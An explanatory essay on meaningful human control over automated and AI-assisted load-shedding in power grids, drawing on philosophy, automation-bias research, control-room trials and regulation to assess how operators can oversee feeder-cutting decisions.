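Philosophers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for control that makes a system respond to the relevant human reasons and leaves an identifiable person properly responsible for what the system does. A company's software can consult a person before nearly every power cut without giving that person meaningful control, because someone who approves whatever appears on the screen has little more influence on the outcome than a timer would.

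### From weapons to civilian systems

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to UN talks about weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons would kill civilians by mistake and that nobody would be responsible for the deaths.

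Those talks continue. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that objections from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept a conference in Geneva in November from agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Instead, a group of experts has two years to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding. The Red Cross still wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

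The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" because, as Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, American officials thought "control" might imply constant human input. The paper quotes a US delegation's argument that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment, whereas automation can carry out a judgment that people have already made. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can trust it. People control a load-shedding relay almost entirely indirectly, through its design and testing.

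### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who cannot go outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, because even a very strong reason doesn't change what they do. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second, because the process isn't their own. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapts both tests to it.

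Their first condition is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its results have to change when those reasons or facts change, so getting the right result isn't enough. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have called any husky in the snow a wolf.

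A feeder ranking can fail in the same way. Suppose software learns to spare the most heavily loaded feeders, and every hospital in the city is on one. The hospitals keep their power, so the ranking appears to protect patients. If a small dialysis clinic then opens on a lightly loaded feeder, the software will cut the clinic's power in a shortage, because it ranks feeders only by load.

The people whose reasons count may be designers, planners or legislators who did their part years earlier. The operator need not be one of them.

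The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

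The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

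### Four properties an engineer can check

An engineer can't work out what to build from these conditions alone. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) used them to derive four properties that are more practical, and illustrated each with automated cars and hiring software. All four apply to load-shedding, though some need more adaptation than others.

One requirement is an explicit statement of where the system may operate, morally as well as technically. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which their automation works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add what the system ought to do there. A load-shedding controller might be technically limited to overloads of up to 200 MW with every meter working. Its moral limits might rule out cutting a feeder that supplies a registered ventilator user, or cutting any feeder twice in a week.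 They accept that moral limits will stay blurred because people disagree about them, and conclude that people rather than software should decide when to depart from them.

People and software also need compatible representations of the situation and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the automation is steering when it has left the steering to the driver. A control-room screen might show "no critical customers" beside a feeder. The operator could conclude that nobody there depends on medical equipment, when the label means only that nobody has registered as depending on it.

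Meaningful human control also requires that people have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. An operator who may reject a list of feeders but cannot see what they supply has authority without ability. FirstEnergy's operators had the same problem in 2003, when they could order load-shedding but could open few of the breakers remotely.

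The last property is that the system's actions are linked to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant choice should realise at the time that it is one. For example, an engineer who raises a clinic's weight from 2 to 3 should know that this may move an outage from the clinic to a row of shops. Investigators should also be able to trace any outage back to the people who set the feeder's rank, approved the weights and confirmed the cut. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only that a responsible person exists, even if nobody could readily identify them.

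Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each of the four properties as a matter of degree. A system must have at least some of each to be under meaningful human control, but even then it may fall short.

### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen approach the question from infrastructure. They describe four ways to combine people and AI and suggest where each belongs.

| Mode | What the person does | Tasks placed there |
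|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds; preventing electrical cascades |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance; steady-state operation |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring the system |
| Human-in-command | Sets goals, limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crisis management; disaster recovery |

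Load-shedding doesn't appear in the criteria, but it fits at least three of the rows. It can prevent a cascade, it is a high-impact action, and in a large emergency it involves the kind of trade-off reserved for people in command. The criteria work well when urgent tasks carry little moral weight and morally weighty ones can wait, but load-shedding can be both urgent and morally weighty.

Splitting the load-shedding decision into parts helps. People can be in command of the ranking and the limits, relays can act alone when frequency collapses, and an operator can supervise a slower cut and approve each step of restoration. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this, since they expect systems to switch between modes or use several at once.

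A relay belongs on both the top and bottom rows of the table because it acts without anyone's approval, but within limits that people set. The rows are therefore not a strict ranking from least to most human control. The fourth mode differs from the others mainly in when people decide, so a company can combine it with any of them.

Drawing on recent technical standards, Sharma and Pursiainen also say that greater autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time. Nobody can interrupt a relay that operates in 0.3 seconds. Sharma and Pursiainen would presumably still accept such a relay, since they allow fully automated action where design and safeguards assure safety. For the relay, that assurance has to come from checks that people make before the emergency.

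### Relays, a hurried approval and an order without a list

Suppose a power company has to cut 500 MW from a city where each feeder carries 10 MW, so 50 feeders must lose power. It could use relays that planners have set under a publicly reviewed plan. It could give an operator two minutes to approve a list of feeders ranked by software. Or it could tell an operator to shed 500 MW without supplying a list.

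During an emergency, the relays respond only to frequency, but over a longer period planners adjust them for reasons about customers. If a clinic opens on a feeder with a relay, planners move the relay elsewhere at the next review. If the regulator decides that one district has had more than its share of cuts, they change the list. The relays therefore track human reasons with a delay, whose length the company can control. If 4 percent of feeders gain or lose a critical customer each year and the company updates the list every January, about 2 percent of feeders are wrongly classified on an average day. With quarterly updates, the figure is 0.5 percent.

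The relays also do well on tracing, because their behaviour is predictable and people who sign a published plan can hardly expect someone else to be held responsible for it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a similar form of advance approval for weapons that act faster than people can think. Commanders would agree on an "advance control directive" before deployment, much as patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. They would first study the system in simulations slowed to human speed. Planners can study a frequency collapse in the same way, one relay at a time.

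The medical comparison has a weakness here, because patients sign directives about their own bodies, whereas planners approve cuts to other people's electricity. Public review only partly makes up for this, and without review the case for relying on the relays is much weaker. If nobody outside the company sees the plan, the planners may be tracking only the company's convenience.

The operator with two minutes to review 50 feeders has 2.4 seconds for each. The tracking condition can be applied to a case in which feeder 31 supplies a nursing home without a working generator. If the operator would very probably approve the list anyway, the cut is responding to whatever produced the ranking, not to the operator's reasons. The ranking may come from a set of weights that a regulator has approved, or from a penalty that an engineer adjusted until training went smoothly.

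Tracing can fail here as it does for the weapon with the overconfident commanders. The operator knows people will ask who approved the cut, but cannot understand in two minutes why the software chose these feeders. The engineers understand the software but may feel little responsibility for its choices, because an operator approves every one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately, and that control need not mean approving every action by hand.

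An operator with no list has the most direct control, since no breaker opens unless the operator chooses it. This may work very well at a small company with 30 feeders, if the operator knows them all. In a large city, the operator is more likely to know which substations will relieve the line than which of them supply clinics. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. Here the immediate reason is the order for 500 MW, which the operator can meet to within one feeder. The company's more distant reason for ranking feeders, protecting patients, has no effect on the result. Much of the New Orleans load-shedding happened roughly this way.

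Such a cut does trace back to people, and the operator is only one of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system's users have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make this check possible. An operator can ask at the start of a shift whether there is a list of feeders to cut in a sudden overload. If managers never prepared one, they bear much of the responsibility for a bad choice.

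So relays can be under more meaningful human control than a software ranking that an operator hurriedly approves. The relays are clearly better if the ranking comes from a learned model whose weights no public body has examined. If the ranking is the publicly reviewed list, the two arrangements track nearly the same reasons, and the operator's approval adds a small chance of catching a mistake. The relays are worse if their own list is years out of date, as it seems to have been for the feeder that supplied Newcastle Airport in 2019.

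Operator approval has an advantage when something important has changed that day and the operator knows about it. To use that advantage, the company has to give the operator fewer decisions. If the software follows the reviewed list and highlights only the three feeders whose status has changed since the last review, the operator has 40 seconds for each in the two minutes available. The operator could probably make three sensible decisions in that time, which would be better than relying on the relays or presenting the full list of 50. Fuxjäger and colleagues leave the final decision with the operator "to preserve human control and accountability", but leaving it with an operator who has no time to evaluate the options preserves much less of either.

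### Objections to the concept

Many critics find the idea of meaningful human control too vague to use. Devitt calls "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu report that the term has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. Even Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cannot say in general how much control is enough.

The vagueness matters less for comparing two arrangements than for writing a law. Forty seconds per feeder is clearly better than 2.4, even without an exact threshold. The tracking condition can also be tested, because it concerns what would happen if the facts were different. A company could run 100 exercises in which one feeder on the list supplies a clinic without a generator, and count how often the clinic keeps its power. If the clinic keeps its power in only 10, the approval is mostly a formality. *Linking Behaviour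 and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) attempts a measurement of this general kind with drivers of partly automated cars, combining data on their behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt.

A more serious problem is that different accounts give opposite answers about the same system. In the weapons debate, some writers insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning beforehand can provide control. Liu and Xu want people to make the final decision in every high-risk operation, with AI only in support. Load-shedding relays would fail that rule if it applied to them, but they can meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

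Meaningful human control of a grid cannot always require a person to decide at the time load is shed, because that would rule out under-frequency relays, which no operator could replace. One can still hold that a person should decide whenever there is time, but then the timing of the decision depends on the emergency and is not part of what control means.

The word "relevant" is also a problem because people's reasons can conflict. A company may want to minimise cost, residents may want equal turns, and a patient's family may want the patient's feeder spared regardless of cost. A controller that always cuts off the cheapest feeders tracks the company's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

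Some philosophers avoid this result by requiring a system to respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not merely to whatever happens to move them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* discusses this view, under which the cost-minimising controller might not count as being under human control. But nobody could tell whether it was under control without first deciding what a fair outage is, and people who disagreed about fairness would also disagree about who was in control.

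It seems better to treat control and fairness as separate questions and let an authorised body decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that automated cars should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority and possibly ignore an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. By the same reasoning, a load-shedding system should follow the approved ranking and not an operator's wish to spare a friend's street. The ranking may still be unfair, but a company that shows its system is under meaningful human control has shown that somebody can answer for the ranking, and critics can take up its fairness with that person.

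### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blaming operators for an automated system's failure protects the technology, the way the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but partly because of instruments that other people had designed.

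The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to the two-minute approval. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood what was happening, and four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If regulators certified load-shedding software on the same basis, software that gave the operator two minutes would be working correctly even if nobody could use that time, and any bad cut would count as the operator's mistake.

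Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and that people are more likely to blame an operator just after a highly publicised event. Load-shedding becomes public within seconds, so grid operators may be more exposed to blame. After the New Orleans cuts, however, officials directed their questions mainly at the companies.

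Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' property on ability and authority rules out unfair blame of this kind, which is a reason to demand meaningful control. But a company may use the phrase without meeting the conditions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that "human in the loop" often serves as reassurance when nobody has shown that the person affects the outcome. They cite the policy researcher Ben Green's warning that requirements for human oversight can let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm. A regulator can guard against this by asking who signed the ranking, what the operator could see, and how often operators have changed a list in exercises. If operators have never changed one, the company should say that the software makes the choice, and the people who approved the software should answer for it.

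### How much carries over from weapons and cars

Very little of this literature is about infrastructure. Beyond weapons, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list applications to automated cars, truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, but none to power grids. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) comes closer, since it applies tracking and tracing to people who work with swarms of robots in civilian emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen write about infrastructure, but their detailed entry for energy concerns drones and other robots that inspect pylons, pipelines and wind farms. The conclusions above about relays and feeder lists are therefore inferences from theories developed for other machines.

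The warnings about people approving decisions they don't understand should also apply to power grids, because they depend on how people and organisations behave rather than on what the machine does. The idea of a safe default does not apply as well. A weapon that holds its fire usually harms nobody at that moment, except in missile defence, and a car can often pull over. A grid close to a cascading failure has no similar option, because the whole system may black out if operators don't disconnect some customers.

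In another respect, the grid is an easier case than warfare, because a grid company can show its plan to the people it may cut off and change the plan when they object, whereas an army cannot consult the people it may attack. A grid company can also remove some of the hardest choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes, so that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists never meets one. Similarly, if a hospital has its own feeder, neither a relay nor a hurried operator has to cut it off to shed the homes next door.

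## Whether operators can use the control they are given

An operator with the authority and time to reject a program's advice may still accept advice that is wrong. Most of the evidence on why this happens comes from aviation and medicine, where psychologists have run experiments for decades. Grid researchers have tested AI advisers on very few people. Two evaluations, published in 2022 and 2025, had nine participants in total.

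### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem that the machine didn't report. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulator, some of them with a computer that announced events they should respond to. When the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer. FirstEnergy's operators apparently made the same mistake in 2003, when their alarm system failed and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

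Experienced people resist wrong automated advice better than inexperienced people do, but it still often misleads them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

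Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received sound advice from a chatbot scored 85 percent on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 percent.

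Grid operators have an advantage over these doctors because they can simulate a proposed cut before making it. The simulation will show whether disconnecting the listed feeders would leave the line overloaded, but not whether it would cut off a nursing home without a generator, because it models only the flow of power. Automation bias is therefore probably most dangerous when operators judge how a cut would affect customers.

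### Losing skill and losing track

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The rest of the time, the operator watches a machine that rarely fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and watching gives them no practice at the work they must take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators intervene least often.

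Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, an operator who has relied on software for years may struggle to decide which breaker to open, even though they will remember how to open it.

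A recent study in medicine suggests that skills can decline quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect bowel growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

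Grid operators have a lot of this kind of skill to lose. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that power grid engineers still look for solutions by hand, drawing on experience, and check them by simulation. A tool that searches for solutions saves engineers time every day but also removes their daily practice.

Operators can also lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is happening on the grid and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people solve navigation problems with an expert system that eventually failed. People who had been passive while the system worked understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the loss of awareness.

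How well operators can use their control also depends on which part of the work the software does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when it failed, especially if it had been choosing actions and not just analysing information. This suggests that software that highlights an overloaded line is less likely to weaken an operator's understanding than software that names the feeders to cut.

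### Too many alarms and too little time

A working group of CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in grid operation between 2022 and 2024. It listed data overload and operators' growing mental load among the problems AI might help with. But a new tool can add to both if it issues its own alerts.

People adjust to unreliable alarms by ignoring some of them. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how people responded to alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time while they worked on another task. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were genuine, so they ignored many real ones. In a serious emergency, even genuine alarms can arrive too fast to read. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the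 Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

In *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice and Keller found that participants searching images for targets relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. This reliance is sensible if the aid is more accurate than a rushed guess, but it also means that operators check the automation least in the emergencies where a wrong cut does the most harm.

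*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports the same conflict between time and certainty in two sessions at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Operators talked through their reasoning as they worked. They had plenty of time the day before a problem but could not be sure where it would occur, and by the time they knew which line was in trouble, they had to act almost at once.

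Mussi and colleagues use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline. An on-screen countdown to that moment would at least show operators how much time they have left for checking.

### Trials with grid operators

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State tested ACAT, a prototype that uses a neural network to help recommend responses to the loss of a line or transformer. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes the trial. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GridOptions, the tool that TenneT has put into its control room to give advice on congestion.

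| | ACAT | GridOptions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 expert | 8 senior operators, of whom 3 also worked on open-ended tasks |
| Task | Resolve seven simulated emergencies, with and without the tool | Find forecast congestion and choose a remedy |
| Main measures | Time, size of the changes made, limits still violated, heart rate, trust, workload | Task success, usability, workload, trust |
| Load-shedding | The tool recommended it; the participant never needed it | Not part of the tasks |

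The expert who tested ACAT mostly did not trust it. In five of the seven scenarios, trust ratings for ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. The expert was slower with the tool in four scenarios, and in one of them took nearly twice as long as on the first attempt without it. With so few trials, the difference in time was not statistically significant. One problem was that ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. The expert reported that understanding the advice took longer than solving the problem.

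ACAT also recommended load-shedding too often, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. The participant resolved every scenario without shedding load. Distrust of ACAT was therefore reasonable here, but it could be dangerous in a real control room. In New York in 1977 and Ohio in 2003, operators needed to shed load and did not. If a tool often recommends load-shedding unnecessarily, operators will learn to dismiss the recommendation even when it is right.

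The expert participant also made a mistake in one scenario with ACAT. The expert tested a set of actions on a study screen and cleared every violation, then carried out only some of them on the main screen, which represented the real grid. The expert was confident that these would be enough, but the simulated grid stayed outside its limits. An operator can misjudge what is needed even after a simulation has identified actions that work.

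The results for GridOptions were much more favourable. On scales from 0 to 100, the operators averaged 90 for completing the tasks and 69 for trust. The three who did the open-ended tasks rated usability at 92 and workload at 0. All eight completed the guided exercise, though four needed some help.

A workload of zero also shows that the tasks were undemanding. Two of the three operators were chosen because they did best in the guided exercise, and some of the researchers worked for TenneT, which uses the tool. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that stress might change the results and that they never had the tool give a poor suggestion. Their study is good evidence that operators can navigate GridOptions, but it gives no evidence about whether they would notice a bad plan.

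Neither trial tested the most important case for load-shedding, in which an operator has a few minutes to approve a list of feeders that contains a serious error.

### When an operator makes the result worse

Even a careful reviewer can do harm if the software is rarely wrong. Suppose an operator rejects 60 percent of bad feeder lists but also replaces 2 percent of good lists with bad ones. If 10 percent of the software's lists are bad, the operator corrects 6 in every 100 and spoils about 2, so the review prevents more mistakes than it causes. If the software improves until only 2 percent are bad, the operator corrects about 1.2 in every 100 and still spoils about 2. The company would then make fewer mistakes without the review.

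In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a model to reach a similar conclusion. A person estimates an unknown number, which could be the megawatts of relief that a line needs, using some evidence and an estimate from an AI system that draws partly on the same evidence. The person treats the two as independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. An operator might make this mistake by feeling reassured when software agrees with a meter reading that the software also used.

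The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

$$L_H = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_{AI} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{H\text{-}AI} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

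for the person alone, the AI alone and the assisted person, where $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$. The last term is the cost of the overlap. In the table, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1 and half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's:

| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted person | Assisted person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
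| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.41 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| 1.6 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.375 |

The assisted person keeps getting better as the AI improves, but the AI does better alone once its precision exceeds about 1.41. If more than half of its evidence overlaps, a weak AI makes the person perform worse than they would without it. With these values of $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$, the assisted person is never the best choice when the overlap is above three-quarters.

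These results depend on the person never learning to allow for the overlap. The last column shows that someone who does will always beat the AI in this example. The model also assumes normally distributed evidence and an overlap that stays fixed as the AI improves. It uses squared error, which treats shedding 50 MW too much and 50 MW too little as equally bad, although shedding too little could black out a city. It also assumes there is a correct answer to estimate, but no measurement can provide one when the choice is between a clinic and a row of shops.

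Still, the model implies that operators can contribute when they have information the software lacks, such as what a hospital has just told them about its generator. If they only read the same meters as the software, they have little to add and may count the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and designing screens that separate new information from what the person already knows.

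### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green drew on evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He warned that such policies can excuse flawed algorithms, because the promise of oversight makes officials comfortable with software they would otherwise reject.

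Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

Green's evidence may not apply to grid operators, because much of it concerns judges and officials who rarely learn whether a decision was right. Grid operators train on simulators and can test advice before acting on it, and the participant in the ACAT trial erred towards distrust. But that trial had only one participant, who used an early prototype, and training may not be enough, since the experienced radiologists also had years of it.

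Another approach is to assume that overseers are unreliable and plan for it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) proposes borrowing safeguards from democratic government, such as term limits, group decisions on important matters and a duty to give reasons publicly. A grid company could rotate the people who review its software and have an outside body check their work.

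Oversight also seems defensible as protection against gross failures. An operator who would miss one bad feeder among 50 may still notice that the software is about to cut power to half a city to relieve a small line. This justifies a stop button, but not a claim that somebody has considered each cut. Green's objection is therefore strongest when a company uses an operator's approval as a reason not to test the software, and weaker when the company has tested both the software and the operators and can show the results.

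### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk, and its recitals describe them as systems that directly protect infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned controller that sheds load to stop a cascade would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a system that only ranks options for an operator would, because the Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. A company would have a weak argument that its operator always decides if the operator has two minutes and almost always accepts the top option.

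Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

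Awareness is a weak requirement, given that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice. The broader requirement that people can oversee the system effectively could achieve more if regulators asked for evidence from exercises once it takes effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in the electricity category.

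North American guidance is less binding. NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024) discusses the use of such tools in control rooms, but companies don't have to follow it because it is not a reliability standard. NERC's mandatory rules on certified operators and authority to shed load apply whatever software operators use.

In another white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT expects real-time recommendations to help operators make better-informed and faster decisions at critical moments. The ACAT trial is a reason to test the gain in speed before relying on it, since advice can slow down an expert who has to interpret it.

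On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that companies must describe twice a year how they use AI and whether each model is generative or uses older machine learning. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

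The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that did not exist a few years ago. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions three uses: inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers. None of these involves deciding who loses power, although an outage model could influence where a company sends its repair crews.

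An inventory is a sensible first step, because a regulator can't examine software it doesn't know about. But a company could list every model it owns without revealing whether its operators ever disagree with one. For any tool that advises on load-shedding, the commission could also ask for the results of exercises in which the advice was wrong.

### Drills, practice and prepared options

A company can test most directly whether operators can use their control by planting a serious error in a feeder list during a drill. The drills should also include many correct lists, because an operator who rejects every list would pass a test with only bad ones.

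A few drills cannot show that operators rarely miss errors. If operators catch the error in all 20 drills, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 60 drills without a miss, the upper limit falls to 5 percent. A control room with 20 operators could reach 60 drills in a year if each operator did three. Operators are probably more suspicious in a drill than on an ordinary night, so even these figures are likely to understate how often they would miss a real error.

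Drills also give operators practice, though not enough to replace daily work. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or use a good simulator if that is impossible. Operators can't practise load-shedding on real customers, but a company could have them solve routine congestion without the software one day a week and then compare their answers with the software's recommendations. The results for pilots suggest that operators should practise diagnosing the problem as well as opening the breakers.

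Preparing options in advance lets operators do some of the thinking when they have more time. Koster and colleagues propose that operators and software work out families of plans the day before and narrow them during the day, leaving only a quick calculation on the affected area for the final minutes. The software would warn the operator if conditions moved outside a plan's limits. Koster and colleagues have not yet tested this design in an emergency. For load-shedding, a day-ahead plan could include the kind of feeder list that Entergy's operators lacked in New Orleans.

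GridOptions offers several plans, which gives operators a reason to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one. This is probably better than a single recommendation when operators have a day to decide, but five plans may be harder to check than one when only two minutes are left.

Amin and colleagues cite research in which explaining an AI's advice did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had more success with screens that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People relied less on wrong advice but liked these screens less. Leyli-abadi and colleagues similarly recommend, in their framework, interfaces that require a person to reflect or contribute, and software that shows operators patterns in their own decisions so they can notice their biases. In a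 control room, asking for the operator's own choice first makes sense for restoration but would waste time when a line is about to fail.

### Independent displays and logs

An operator can check software's advice only against an independent source of information. A separate display of frequency, line loadings and voltages lets the operator see whether the advice fits the state of the grid. It should also show when each reading last changed, so that the operator doesn't mistake a frozen screen for a stable grid. At FirstEnergy in 2003, a simple light showing that the alarm program was still running might have saved the operators more than an hour. If the separate display and the software take their data from the same faulty meter, the operator needs another source, such as a neighbouring company's reading of the same line.

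Logs help people learn from an emergency afterward, though they don't help the operator during it. The record should include what the software recommended, which version produced it, what the operator could see, what the operator did and when. In the ACAT trial, the researchers recorded every action on both screens, which allowed them to discover that the participant had carried out fewer actions than planned. Without that record, they might have blamed the software for the violations that remained.

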